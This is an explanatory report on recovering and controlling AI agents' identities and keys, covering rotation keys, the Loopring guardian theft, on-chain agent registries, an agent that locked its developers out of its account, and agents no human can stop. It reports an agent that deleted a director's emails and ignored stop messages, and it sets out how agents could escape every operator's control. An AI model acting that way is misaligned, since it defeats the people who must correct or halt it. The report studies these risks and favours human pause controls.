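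One objection is that a harmful agent could also leave its host. Suppose a host suspends an agent for sending fake invoices. The agent's operator could sign one operation with an offline key, restore the posts from a backup, and have the agent running at a more lenient host that afternoon with the same name and followers. The first host couldn't prevent this because the operator's key outranks its own.

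Portability helps a swindler less than this suggests, because a swindler can already abandon one name and create another for free. A swindler who keeps the old name also keeps its record. The log shows each change of host, and a supplier that has blocked the identifier doesn't have to find the agent again after it moves. Independent groups on the network also publish warning labels about accounts, and these labels can follow an identifier to its new host. The objection is stronger when only the first host knows what the agent did. Suppliers would then see a good record and a recent move, and the move could have an innocent explanation.

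Hosts also make mistakes. At the same conference in March, Bluesky's moderators suspended a bot that was answering attendees' questions and restored it by the next day without an explanation, as astral100 reported. A right to leave gives operators some protection against a host's decisions, but Bluesky's moderators can hide an account from the Bluesky app wherever the account is hosted.

The operator should keep rotation keys where the agent's software can't reach them. In astral100's submission, the operator manages the agent's identifier and uses key rotation to stay in control. The submission also describes an agent that deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment, despite an instruction to ask first. The agent ignored messages telling it to stop, and the director had to disconnect the machine. If an agent like that could use its own top-ranked rotation key,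 it could lock its operator out of its identifier, and disconnecting the machine wouldn't give the operator back control of it.

Some agent developers on the network also use a pair of public records. The agent's account names its operator in one, and the operator confirms this in the other. Other people are supposed to trust the claim only if the two match. If someone takes over the agent's account, the operator can delete the confirmation without a rotation key, even after the 72 hours have passed. This doesn't recover the identifier, but anyone who checks can see that the operator no longer takes responsibility for it.

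## Guardians who approve a recovery: the Loopring wallet theft

Any one of the ranked keys listed for a did:plc identifier can take over the identifier if nobody objects in time. Some cryptocurrency wallets instead require several guardians to agree before a new key gains control. But in June 2024 a thief emptied 58 wallets made by the company Loopring, mostly by getting the approval of a single guardian that Loopring ran.

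### How guardians replace a key

Whoever has the key to an ordinary cryptocurrency account controls it. A smart-contract wallet is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. The program holds the money and contains the rules for moving it. The owner can change the key without changing the wallet's address.

Suppose the bicycle maker gives buyer-7 a wallet like this to pay suppliers. Yuan (2025), in *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework*, describes guardian recovery for an identifier, and the same steps work for a wallet:

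1. At set-up, the company names its guardians, say five, and the number who must approve a recovery, say three.
2. After losing its key, the company creates a new one on another machine and contacts the guardians outside the blockchain, for example by phone.
3. Three guardians each sign a message to the wallet that approves the new key.
4. The wallet checks the signatures and starts a time lock, a delay of perhaps 24 hours before the change takes effect.
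5. During the delay, anyone who has the old key can cancel the change.
6. If nobody cancels, the wallet replaces the old key with the new one.

Spark's *Social Recovery* points out that guardians can't spend the money directly. Three dishonest guardians could approve their own key and use it to spend the money, but the time lock gives the company a day to notice and cancel. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues describe similar rules in existing wallets from Argent and Safe. Argent's requires approval from a majority of guardians and a 48-hour wait. In Safe's, a named helper proposes new owners, and the current owners can cancel during a delay.

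If the old key can cancel a recovery, a thief who has that key can cancel every recovery the company starts and spend the money in the meantime. Guardians could stop the spending if they were able to lock the wallet, a power that blocmates' *Loopring Hack* (2024) says Loopring's guardians had. To prevent endless cancellations, the wallet could ignore the old key when four of the five guardians approve a recovery. Four dishonest guardians could then take the wallet without the owner being able to object, but that seems less likely than the theft of one key.

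### How agents come to use these wallets

Agents need wallets when they pay for things themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) discusses x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request. An agent with full control of a wallet could empty it after one bad instruction, so the owner needs a way to limit its spending. Cronian and Johnson (2026), in *ERC-8196*, define a wallet that carries out an agent's transaction only if it comes with cryptographic proof that it follows the owner's policy. (ERCs are numbered standards for Ethereum, a large blockchain for smart contracts.)

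The bicycle maker could then give buyer-7 a key that works only within the policy, and keep a separate owner's key offline, like a rotation key, for changing the policy or replacing buyer-7's key. The company would need the guardians only if the owner's key were lost or stolen.

An agent that already has an ordinary Ethereum account can also get guardians. OpenZeppelin (2026) explains that an upgrade in May 2025 made features such as guardian recovery available to these accounts without changing their addresses. However, Becerra Sanchez and colleagues warn that anyone with the account's original key can still bypass the new rules. Guardians can help an owner who has lost that key, but they can't lock out a thief who has it.

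### What the ERC-8004 registry provides

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The first registry opened on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) counted 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains by mid-May. Most were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

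The registry issues a token for each agent, and whoever owns the token controls the agent's entry. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) distinguishes the owner's address from the agent wallet, the address whose key the agent uses to sign. The owner can sell the token, edit the agent's description or authorise a new agent wallet. The bicycle maker can therefore replace buyer-7's signing key while keeping the token in a safer place.

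In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), only the agent's own address could change its entry, so the key on the agent's server also controlled its identity.

If the bicycle maker loses the owner's key, it can't regain control through the registry, because Ethereum's *ERC-8004* contains no recovery procedure. Buyer-7 could go on signing, but nobody could update its entry or replace its signing key if that key were stolen. The company can avoid this by holding the token in a smart-contract wallet with guardians. After a recovery, the wallet has a new key but the same address, so buyer-7 keeps its token, reputation and signing key.

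This also makes a wrongful recovery harder for suppliers to see. When a token moves to another address, the registry clears the agent wallet, and the new owner has to authorise a new one publicly. If a thief takes over the owner's wallet through its guardians, the token doesn't move, so a supplier who watches only the registry would notice nothing until the thief changed buyer-7's entry. Suppliers should therefore watch the owner's wallet too.

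Selling an agent is easy by comparison. Its reputation stays with the token, so the buyer gets the agent's whole history. Quicknode defends this because agents sometimes change owners for good reasons, such as when one company acquires another. But a swindler could buy buyer-7's token for its year of good reviews and attach a different service to it. A buyer also might not get the original agent, since an ordinary token transfer doesn't include the model or the memory. Ethereum has a draft standard for transferring those too.

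*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes non-transferable tokens so that an owner can't sell an agent's reputation. But the owner could still sell control of the wallet that holds the token, and an honest owner couldn't move the token to a safer wallet.

A key can also be lost when its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes a fictional standard from 2035 that lets heirs claim an agent with its reputation intact. Guardians could already do something similar by approving a key for the heir, but they would have to decide between rival heirs without a court's powers.

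Anyone who can replace a registry's code could presumably also reassign any agent's token, whatever guardians the agent's owner had chosen. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a version for the Filecoin blockchain, is upgradeable, and the deployment has an owner.

### The theft

Loopring, which builds trading software on Ethereum, had advertised its product as "Ethereum's most secure wallet", according to The Block's *Loopring suffers $5 million hack after 'Guardian' two-factor authentication service is compromised* (2024). Customers had over 40,000 of these wallets. The default guardian was the Loopring Official Guardian, an account the company controlled. Customers could add other guardians, such as friends or a second wallet of their own.

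A recovery required approval from a majority of the wallet's guardians, as Mishra, Colombo and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo*. Loopring was the default guardian, so its approval alone was enough for customers who had added no others. Its system approved a recovery for anyone who entered the code it had sent to the email address on file.

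Loopring's *Postmortem Incident Report and Path Forward*, published in October 2024, explains how the thief used this on 9 June:

1. The thief broke into the server that held customers' verification details and gained the ability to change them.
2. The thief replaced the affected customers' details with email addresses of their own.
3. The thief requested recoveries, and Loopring's system emailed the codes to those addresses.
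4. The thief entered the codes, and the Official Guardian approved the thief's keys.
5. The wallets accepted the new keys, and the thief moved the money out.

The thief also restored the original details afterwards. The 58 wallets lost about $5 million, an average of roughly $86,000 each. Many other customers presumably had only the default guardian too, so the thief may have picked the richest wallets. The wallets' code worked correctly, because a majority of the guardians had approved each recovery.

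Three or four of the 58 wallets (the postmortem gives both numbers) had a second guardian. In each case it was another Loopring wallet whose only guardian was the Official Guardian, so both guardians depended on the same server. Once the thief had taken over the guardian wallet, they controlled both approvals.

In April, a thief had already stolen some of Loopring's own funds, and the company found that several employees had access to a powerful key that nobody managed strictly. It replaced its keys but didn't check its servers thoroughly. After the June wallet theft, investigators found malware on the servers with traces going back to 19 April, seven weeks before that theft.

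Loopring said it could do nothing to offset the victims' losses. The police in Singapore declined to take the company's report because none of the victims was Singaporean and the server was in the United States.

Loopring's staff now review every recovery request, and the company advises customers to name at least three guardians. The advice is sound, but Loopring had already warned customers before the theft about relying on one guardian. Human review might not have stopped this thief, since a reviewer who checked the customer records would have found the thief's email address there. But a sudden burst of requests might have looked suspicious.

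A time lock would probably have helped more, because the owners could have used their existing keys to cancel the recoveries during a delay like Argent's 48 hours. But an email warning from Loopring could have gone to the thief, so owners would have needed a warning from a source Loopring's server didn't control, such as a program watching the wallet on the blockchain.

*Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that a wallet with a centralised guardian is just a centralised wallet. Its test is whether a government could force the guardians to take the user's money. Most of the emptied Loopring wallets fail that test. A company could still be useful as one guardian of five, because it could help with a recovery but couldn't carry one out alone.

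### How many approvals to require

Suppose the wallet's five guardians have the same odds as in the earlier example, a 5% chance each of falling to a thief and a 10% chance of being unavailable. If they fail independently, the chance that the thief compromises exactly *k* of them is:

*P*(*k*) = C(5, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁻ᵏ

C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* guardians from five. If the wallet requires three approvals, the thief succeeds with three, four or five guardians:

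- Exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003%
- All five: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12%. The company is locked out if at least three guardians are unavailable. The same method, with 10% in place of 5%, gives 0.81% + 0.045% + 0.001%, or about 0.86%.

If there is also a 1% chance that all five guardians are compromised at once, as might happen if they shared an email system, the thief's chance of getting three approvals rises to 1% + (99% × 0.12%), or about 1.1%.

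| Approvals required | Wrongful recovery if guardians are independent | Wrongful recovery with the added 1% risk | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.1% |

When three approvals are required, the shared weakness accounts for about nine-tenths of the thief's chance of success. Requiring a fourth approval hardly reduces the thief's chance but makes lockout more than nine times as likely.

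Adding guardians also does little to protect against a thief who can compromise them all at once. With nine independent guardians and five approvals required, the risk of wrongful recovery falls to 0.003% and the risk of lockout to 0.09%. But a 1% chance that all nine are compromised together brings the risk of wrongful recovery back up to 1.0%.

A time lock is more useful here. If the company notices and cancels nine out of ten wrongful recoveries, the 1.1% falls to 0.11%. This works only if the attack on the guardians doesn't also disable the company's alarm.

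### The evidence from 77 recovery systems

The 5% and 10% in this calculation are guesses, and published research offers little to replace them with. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues reviewed recovery systems by searching four databases in October 2025 and following references until they found no new papers. They scored 312 studies for quality, kept 118 recent ones with high scores, then narrowed these to the 77 that described recovery in enough detail and were relevant to finance. For each system they recorded what it restores, which failures it handles, who authorises the recovery, what state it leaves behind, and other details, such as the type of evidence.

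| What the system does | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Restores the same secret | 38 |
| Gives control to a new key or by another new route | 16 |
| Combines the two | 16 |
| Extracts keys or evidence, as in a criminal investigation | 5 |
| Sets requirements or analyses combinations of methods | 2 |

In 46 of the 77 systems, the owner recovers the same secret or an equivalent one. The reviewers found that many papers don't explain whether to replace it in case a thief has it too. The smart-contract wallet in Yuan's design avoids this problem because the guardians approve a new key.

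The reviewers' records also somewhat support their warning that protection against lockout invites abuse. Collusion comes up for 22 systems and coercion for 8, and the reviewers consider the 8 a minimum because few designers analyse coercion formally. These numbers measure how often researchers discuss a danger, not how often it occurs. Loopring is a real example of such abuse, since the thief took customers' wallets by using the default guardian, which existed to help customers who had lost a device.

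Most of the evidence is technical. The 77 papers include 56 prototypes, 50 performance benchmarks and 28 formal proofs, but only three user studies and one report of operational use. That report is about a forensic tool, so the review contains no operational evidence on how often owners get their keys back or thieves succeed.

One of the user studies is relevant to guardians. Its 18 participants each gave physical pieces of a secret to five people and later had to collect any three. The method was practical, but collecting the pieces could take days or weeks. If the bicycle maker needs buyer-7 back the same day, assuming a 10% chance that a guardian is unavailable may be far too optimistic. None of the three studies tested recovery while an attacker was trying to interfere.

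### Choosing guardians for an agent

A good guardian for buyer-7 is easy to reach, knows the bicycle maker well enough to spot an impostor, and doesn't depend on the same systems as the other guardians. The head of purchasing and the finance director know the company best, but they probably share an email system and could both leave in the same year. An outside accountant or lawyer is more independent. A long-standing supplier would know buyer-7's habits, but might refuse to help during a dispute over an invoice.

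Guardians don't all need to understand cryptocurrency. *ERC-7093* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard interface for guardians who prove their identity without using a blockchain account. The company could also make its own spare key one of the guardians. *Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism* objects that a backup wallet becomes the weakest link. That is true if the wallet can approve a recovery alone, but much less so if it has one vote in five.

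The company also needs to remember which guardians it chose. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which users struggled to recall three of their four helpers. A written list solves this, but a thief who finds it knows whom to deceive or threaten. A smart-contract wallet may also reveal its guardians publicly on the blockchain.

Mishra and colleagues' own system, Apollo, hides the helpers by giving each of the owner's contacts a piece of data. Only the real helpers' pieces can rebuild the key, but the fake pieces look the same. In their tests, an attacker with the pieces from half the contacts had less than a 0.1% chance of success. After a loss, the owner's software tries combinations of pieces as the owner gets back in touch with people. With 30 contacts this takes 0.12 seconds, compared with over 25 hours for a simpler version. But Apollo restores the old key, so it would suit buyer-7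 only after a loss.

Other agents are appealing guardians because they can answer within seconds at any hour and could compare a request with months of records. But agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a forged request deceives a model 5% of the time. If all five guardians use that model and respond identically, the thief has a 5% chance of getting the approvals needed, about 43 times the 0.12% chance if the guardians erred independently. An outage at the model's provider could also make all five unavailable at once.

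Using different models isn't enough if the agents share a host, because an intruder there could copy all their keys without deceiving any of them. It also isn't enough if the agents share an operator, who could order them all to approve.

Independent agents are hard to find through the ERC-8004 registry. Xiong and colleagues found that 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents on Ethereum. Some of those wallets belong to platforms that register agents for other people, so agents with the same owner may have different operators. Different addresses may also belong to the same person. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of the accounts that review agents on each blockchain as probably coordinated, based on where those accounts got their first money.

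A high rating isn't a good reason to trust an agent as a guardian either. On the Base blockchain, posting a review costs about a quarter of a cent, and one perfect score is enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* also finds that agents in the registry rarely interact with each other, so few of them would have dealt with buyer-7 enough to recognise a false request.

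It therefore seems best to give agents at most one of the five approvals and to use them mainly to warn people about recovery requests. An agent could phone two employees during the time lock whenever someone requests a recovery. A thief who took over that agent could stop the calls but couldn't approve a new key. For buyer-7, the five approvals could come from the finance director, the outside accountant, a lawyer, a commercial recovery service and a spare key in a bank vault. Any three would be enough to approve a recovery, with a delay of 48 hours.

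Before relying on this group, the company should list the email provider, login service and host that each guardian's approval depends on, and do the same for any wallet that serves as a guardian. If the Loopring customers with two guardians had done this, they would have found that both approvals depended on the Official Guardian.

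## Agents whose keys no person holds

In every arrangement so far, some person or company could take control of an agent's identity, alone or with others. A few builders have tried to prevent this by giving an agent the only copy of its own keys. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) calls such agents self-sovereign. Nobody is supposed to be able to take over a self-sovereign agent. Buyer-7 is autonomous, because it acts without constant supervision, but it is not self-sovereign, because the bicycle maker can replace its keys.

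A program cannot easily keep a secret from whoever runs the computer, because an administrator can normally read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading its contents. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there.

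### How tee_hee_he locked out its developers

On 29 October 2024, developers from an AI company and an Ethereum research group launched tee_hee_he, an AI agent with its own account on X. Their write-up, Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, explains that followers of earlier agents couldn't tell whether a human was writing the posts. Even if developers promised to forget an agent's password, they couldn't prove they had forgotten it.

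The agent's Ethereum wallet was the easy part, because the protected program could generate a new private key and never send it anywhere. The X account was harder because a human already knew its password. The program took it over in four steps:

1. The developers gave the program the login for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed its password to one that only the program knew.
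2. The program logged in to X through an automated browser and changed that password too.
3. It linked the X account to the email address it now controlled, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open login sessions.
4. It approved an OAuth token for its own use and began posting every 30 minutes.

The third step matters as much as the new passwords because someone could still get in through a phone number that can reset a password, a connected app that may hold a working token, or an old session that is still logged in. The bicycle maker would need to remove the same means of access if it took over an agent's account from a vendor.

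Just after the password change, the program obtained an attestation with four main parts:

- a hash of the whole software image and its settings
- the name of the X account, which the program added only after taking exclusive control
- whether the machine's firmware was a version known to be secure
- a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, which made the processor.

A sceptic could read the published source code, build it and compare the resulting hash with the one in the attestation. If the hashes matched and Intel's signature was valid, the published program had taken over the account. The sceptic still had to judge whether that program could leak the password, which takes skill that few followers of an X account have.

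Exclusive control didn't stop strangers from exploiting the agent's name. According to Phala's *Truth of AI Agent*, someone created a cryptocurrency called $TEE, without the developers' involvement, 34 minutes after they announced the agent.

### How control returned

Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account's credentials in a log that the human administrator could read. The administrator could then take back the account or give it to another agent. This was a form of escrow whose only release condition was time, so a guardian could not refuse the release, nor could an impostor request it early.

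The developers could also stop the agent at any point by unplugging the one machine that ran it. But doing so in the first week might have destroyed the only copy of the passwords and permanently locked everyone out of the account. A safer version would save an encrypted copy of the passwords elsewhere, for release on the same date.

After the seven days, followers could no longer be sure who was posting. Nous Research mentions that an agent could get around this by signing each post with a private key that never leaves the protected program. An administrator with the X password could then publish posts but not sign them.

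### A network computed from its key

The bicycle maker could replace buyer-7's model overnight, and the suppliers' signature checks would still pass. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent whose model can't change this way, because software computes the model from the agent's private key.

The agent runs on the test network of Solana, a blockchain, where the currency has no value. It is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Setting it up takes three steps:

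1. The owner generates a private key. A standard function called HKDF turns the key into 1,664 random-looking bytes, which provide the weights. The same key always gives the same weights, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from them.
2. The owner's computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. This one proves that the agent's public key and a hash of its weights both come from the same private key.
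3. A program on Solana checks the proof and records the public key and the hash.

The weights are *W* = HKDF(*private key*, *label*), where the label is fixed text. The blockchain stores the hash of *W*.

At each later step, the network combines its previous internal state with a new input to produce a new state and an output. The program on Solana accepts the step only if all of these hold:

- The weights used have the hash recorded at the start.
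- The step begins from the state in which the last accepted step ended.
- A new zero-knowledge proof shows that the network computed the step correctly.
- The agent's private key has signed the new state.

The signature alone keeps out a stranger who doesn't have the key. The check on the weights constrains the operator, who has the key and could otherwise swap the network without telling anyone. The program rejected a step Suzuki submitted with different weights, a repeat of an old step, and signatures from the wrong key. Suzuki staged all these attacks, so they show that the checks work as designed, but not how they would hold up against a determined outsider.

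In the main test, the agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days, about one every 20 minutes, and the program on Solana rejected none of them. The software on the agent's host restarted twice and resumed from the state recorded on Solana.

This is still a long way from an agent that could buy tyres. The weights are untrained random numbers, and ordinary training would break their link to the key. Each proof took about 39 seconds on a graphics card for a network of 416 weights, whereas large language models have billions. Suzuki expects the computing power needed for a proof to grow roughly in line with the amount of calculation being proved.

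### What happens if the key leaks

The private key is stored unencrypted on one computer. Anyone who copies it gets the agent's full authority, and Suzuki states that the protocol offers no recovery. The owner can only abandon the identity and start another, with no link on the blockchain to the old agent's history. Computing a replacement key from the old one wouldn't help, because the thief could compute it too.

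Suzuki proposes two remedies but has built neither. The owner could commit to a separate recovery key when creating the agent, much as a KERI operator commits to the next key. Or a separately governed threshold credential, which several parties must use together, could authorise a new key. In both cases the new authority has to come from fresh randomness that the thief can't derive from the stolen key. Outsiders could then check on the blockchain that the new key is the rightful successor.

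Either remedy gives someone power over the agent again. If the agent kept the recovery key on the same computer, a thief would probably take both keys, so another person or machine has to keep it. Under the current design, a new key would also produce new weights, so the recovered agent could keep its name and history but not its original network.

### Why people want agents like this

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying self-sovereign agents and analysed ten public talks. They found that the main motive for deploying these agents was distrust of people. One interviewee said that investors are more comfortable when an agent holds the keys, because no human can suddenly sell off its assets. Another argued that anyone who asks the public to deposit money with an agent should be able to prove that it has no back door. Others wanted agents that no single company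 could edit or censor. An agent can also keep carrying out a group's policy after the people who wrote it have left.

Suppose 20 bicycle shops pool $200,000 to buy tyres together, and none of them wants a competitor to hold the money. If an agent has the only keys, no shop's manager can steal the fund, send orders in the agent's name or shut the agent out of its account. This protection matters much less for Buyer-7, because it spends one company's money on that company's business.

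But keeping people away from an agent's keys doesn't make the agent reliable. Language models can deceive people as well as make mistakes, although one interviewee said that AI systems don't trick people as humans do. They are also easy to mislead. In Spore.fun, an experiment with self-sovereign agents, strangers flooded an agent's X feed with messages about a cryptocurrency until it believed that it owned some. A thief could steal from the tyre fund without its agent's key by persuading the agent to pay a false invoice.

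### Nobody to stop it, repair it or pay for the damage

If an ordinary agent started paying false invoices, its operator could disable it and correct the fault. One interviewee said that an agent inside a trusted execution environment is very hard to stop unless its builders planned for this. It is also hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good, because a copy might start up again. Agents in another interviewee's app published material that violated the community's norms, and nobody could delete it.

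Builders can include a stop switch, but Hu and colleagues point out that this restores the human control the builders were trying to remove. On Spore.fun, the server instead stopped running an agent automatically if the market value of its cryptocurrency fell for two weeks. But market value is a poor measure of harm. An agent that profits from fraud would survive, and a rival with enough money might be able to shut down an honest agent by pushing down the price.

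Liability is also unclear. Those who might have to pay include the agent's developer, the owners of the machines that run it and the people who hold its cryptocurrency. One interviewee thought that developers who control whether an agent keeps running remain legally responsible for what it does. That seems fair, but developers who gave up that control should not be excused. Someone who launches an agent they can't stop has chosen to expose other people to that risk, and a law that excused them would encourage others to do the same.

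These interviews are better evidence of what builders want than of how often such agents cause harm. Hu and colleagues recruited a small sample from known developers and their contacts, and it included nobody an agent had harmed.

Some builders reconsider how an agent should be governed once it holds a lot of money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen and later held cryptocurrency worth millions. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, considered setting up a charitable trust to own the assets, with a board of trustees to guide the agent.

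### Who still has power over these agents

People can still have power over an agent even when nobody holds its keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that having a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because operators can shut down the models or servers it needs. One of the builders Hu and colleagues interviewed said that most agents collapse when someone cuts off their data or their access to outside services.

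| Who | tee_hee_he in its first seven days | Suzuki's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Could switch off the machine | Can stop the agent, or copy its key and act as the agent |
| The chip maker | Could presumably vouch for a false attestation | Has no special role |
| Whoever updates the code | Nobody, according to the developers | Nobody for the rules on Solana, but the operator controls the software on the host |
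| The network and other services | X could suspend the account, and OpenRouter, which handled requests to the language model, could refuse or alter them | The test network's operator could reset it |

The power to update an agent's code is easy to overlook. A builder in the interviews described a system in which one key, several keys together or a vote can authorise changes to a protected agent. Whoever controls those changes could install a version that discloses the agent's private key, so the shops in the tyre fund should ask who can update the agent before asking who has its keys.

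Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the programs on Solana on 2 August 2026. This prevents both tampering and repairs. In an extended version of the agent, a stranger with a copy of a new agent's registration proof can register that agent first with the wrong settings, which blocks the real registration. Suzuki knows how to close this gap, but the fix would require a new program because nobody can edit the existing one.

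The extended version also gives whoever funds the agent some control. Each step costs 10,000 lamports, a small unit of Solana's currency, and the agent can't continue once its balance falls to 10 million. In one test it began with 12 million lamports and had 10.32 million left after 168 steps, enough for about 32 more. The operator could stop the agent by not adding money, but anyone else could add some, so an accomplice could keep a harmful agent running.

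This version also needs a designated service to sign each input, and the agent stops if the service withholds its signature. In the tests, the operator also held that signing key, so the agent depended on one person for its computer, money and inputs, even though the program on Solana had no human administrator.

### The 2025 attacks on protected processors

An agent like tee_hee_he relies on its host being unable to read the protected memory. In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that a host with physical access could read it cheaply. KU Leuven announced that its researchers and the University of Birmingham had extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer Intel and AMD servers using second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at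 about $170,000.

Chuang and colleagues also obtained a secret key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestations, which let them sign false attestations for software running without protection. Their attack defeated the guarantees of Intel's technology for every application that relied on dstack, the framework that had run tee_hee_he. A dishonest host could have used the method to keep a copy of an agent's password while appearing to prove that only the agent had it. There is no sign that anyone did this to tee_hee_he, whose seven days ended almost a year before the researchers published the attack.

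These attacks require physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system. An intruder would find this difficult in a guarded data centre, but the machine's owner can do both without being rushed.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's protection doesn't cover such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Their position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts it to guard the building. But it is a serious problem for self-sovereign agents, whose builders use these processors so that nobody has to trust the host.

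Some services have responded by checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. These checks make a secret attack much harder, but users then have to trust the data centre's operator and whoever keeps the list. The operator can also switch off the agent. An attack that costs $1,000 isn't worthwhile against an agent with $500 in its wallet, but it would be for the shops' $200,000.

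### Removing the remaining controls

Future agents may depend on fewer people. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that AI systems may soon be able to pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* describes agents whose weights are spread over many places, so no human can stop them by shutting down just one. It distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones, though it expects some agents to be both. An agent that pays its own bills by selling honest translations might harm nobody, but people would have few ways to stop it if it became harmful.

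Suzuki explains how a series of improvements could produce such an agent. If the agent earned money, it would no longer need the operator's funds. Splitting its private key between several computers would prevent any single host from seizing it, and a committee could replace the one service that signs the agent's inputs. The agent might also create child agents with keys derived from its own. Each change has a good purpose, such as surviving a broken computer, but together they would remove every way one operator can now halt the agent.

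For this reason, Suzuki wants a group to be able to vote to pause an agent, and wants this in place before anyone lets agents both earn money and reproduce. The tyre fund could use the same idea. Any five of the 20 shops could pause payments for a week but not make them, and the program could return the unspent money to all the shops after 90 days. This would prevent a faulty agent from keeping the fund forever without letting a manager steal it.

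## SoulAuth and the problem of recovering a copied or altered agent

If five shops pause the tyre fund's agent, somebody then has to decide what to restart. Unlike a bank letting a customer back into an account, the agent's operator has to ask whether someone has copied the agent, retrained its model, rolled it back to an earlier state or planted false memories in it. A changed model would be detectable in Suzuki's agent, because its weights come from its key. But an ordinary agent's key works for every version, so a recovery can give a valid key to a copied or altered agent.

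Suppose somebody plants a false memory in buyer-7 on day 10 of the month, saying that the head of purchasing has approved a new saddle supplier. An employee notices on day 14. The company saves a copy of the agent every week, and the last one from before the tampering is from day 7. Since then buyer-7 has placed three orders, which the suppliers have accepted but not yet delivered:

- Day 8: $12,000 of tyres from a regular supplier
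- Day 11: $9,000 of bearings from another regular supplier
- Day 12: $19,000 of saddles from the new supplier

Nobody has stolen a key, and all three orders have valid signatures.

### What SoulAuth keeps constant

SoulAuth, the identity system that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps one identity record for an agent while its credentials, software and machines change. An administrator can retire the record but may never give its identifier to another agent. Past events stay attributed to the identity they belonged to at the time.

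An agent can lose some parties' trust even if it is still the same agent. If the bicycle maker moves buyer-7 to a new server, relying parties have to decide again whether to accept a login from before the move.

SoulAuth also has a rule that authentication doesn't confer authority. A successful login proves that a request comes from buyer-7, and a separate system decides whether buyer-7 may order saddles. During a recovery, the company can therefore let a restored buyer-7 log in and read its mail before allowing it to spend anything.

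Another rule is that restoring old data must not restore cancelled trust. Suppose the company cancelled one of buyer-7's credentials on day 9. If it restored its identity database from day 7 along with the agent, that credential would work again. The company should therefore roll back the agent but not the identity records.

Wang and colleagues report that the software only partly conforms to its design so far. Version 0.1.0 passed 188 unit tests, 355 integration checks and 61 design checks, but it fails nine other design checks. One gap is that the software doesn't yet keep people's credentials fully separate from their identities. Another is that some records of past events refer to a user number designed for people instead of the lasting identity, which could make it harder to establish what an agent did on a given day.

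SoulAuth can record that events before and after a change belong to one identity, but by design it doesn't determine whether an agent whose memory or model has changed is still "the same mind". If the day-7 and day-14 copies both had valid credentials, both could log in as buyer-7.

### One allowance for all the versions

Suppose the company lets buyer-7 spend $100,000 a month and then copies it, so that one copy can buy tyres while the other buys bearings. If each copy inherits the allowance, together they can spend $200,000 without either exceeding its own limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, use a similar example to argue that limits have to cover all the versions together. Their proposal keeps a ledger of authority outside the agents. Every payment or other protected action has to pass through a checkpoint, which consults the ledger.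 The rules are:

- Replacement: One transaction stops the old version and starts the new one, so both are never active together.
- Fork: One transaction stops the original and divides its remaining authority between the copies.
- Rollback: An old version returns as a new one, with a new number and fresh approval. Money already spent stays spent, and used approvals stay used.
- Revocation: Cancelling a version also blocks its descendants, including any that were offline at the time.
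- Fresh start: Once no version is active, an outside authority can issue a new allowance that doesn't derive from the old one.

For money, the ledger enforces this limit:

*S* + Σ *bᵢ* ≤ *G*

*S* is what all the versions have spent so far, *bᵢ* is what active version *i* may still spend, and *G* is the original allowance. If buyer-7 has spent $30,000 when the company forks it, the copies could get $40,000 and $30,000, because the three amounts add up to the original $100,000.

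In a rollback, the restored version counts as a descendant of the one it replaces. So if the bicycle maker revoked the tampered version instead of replacing it, the ledger would reject the restored copy too, and the company would need a fresh start.

Zhu and Wang prove that the rules hold through any sequence of these operations, given ten assumptions. No version can regain authority through a rollback or approve its own activation. The assumptions include a ledger that nobody can rewrite and a checkpoint that no protected action can bypass.

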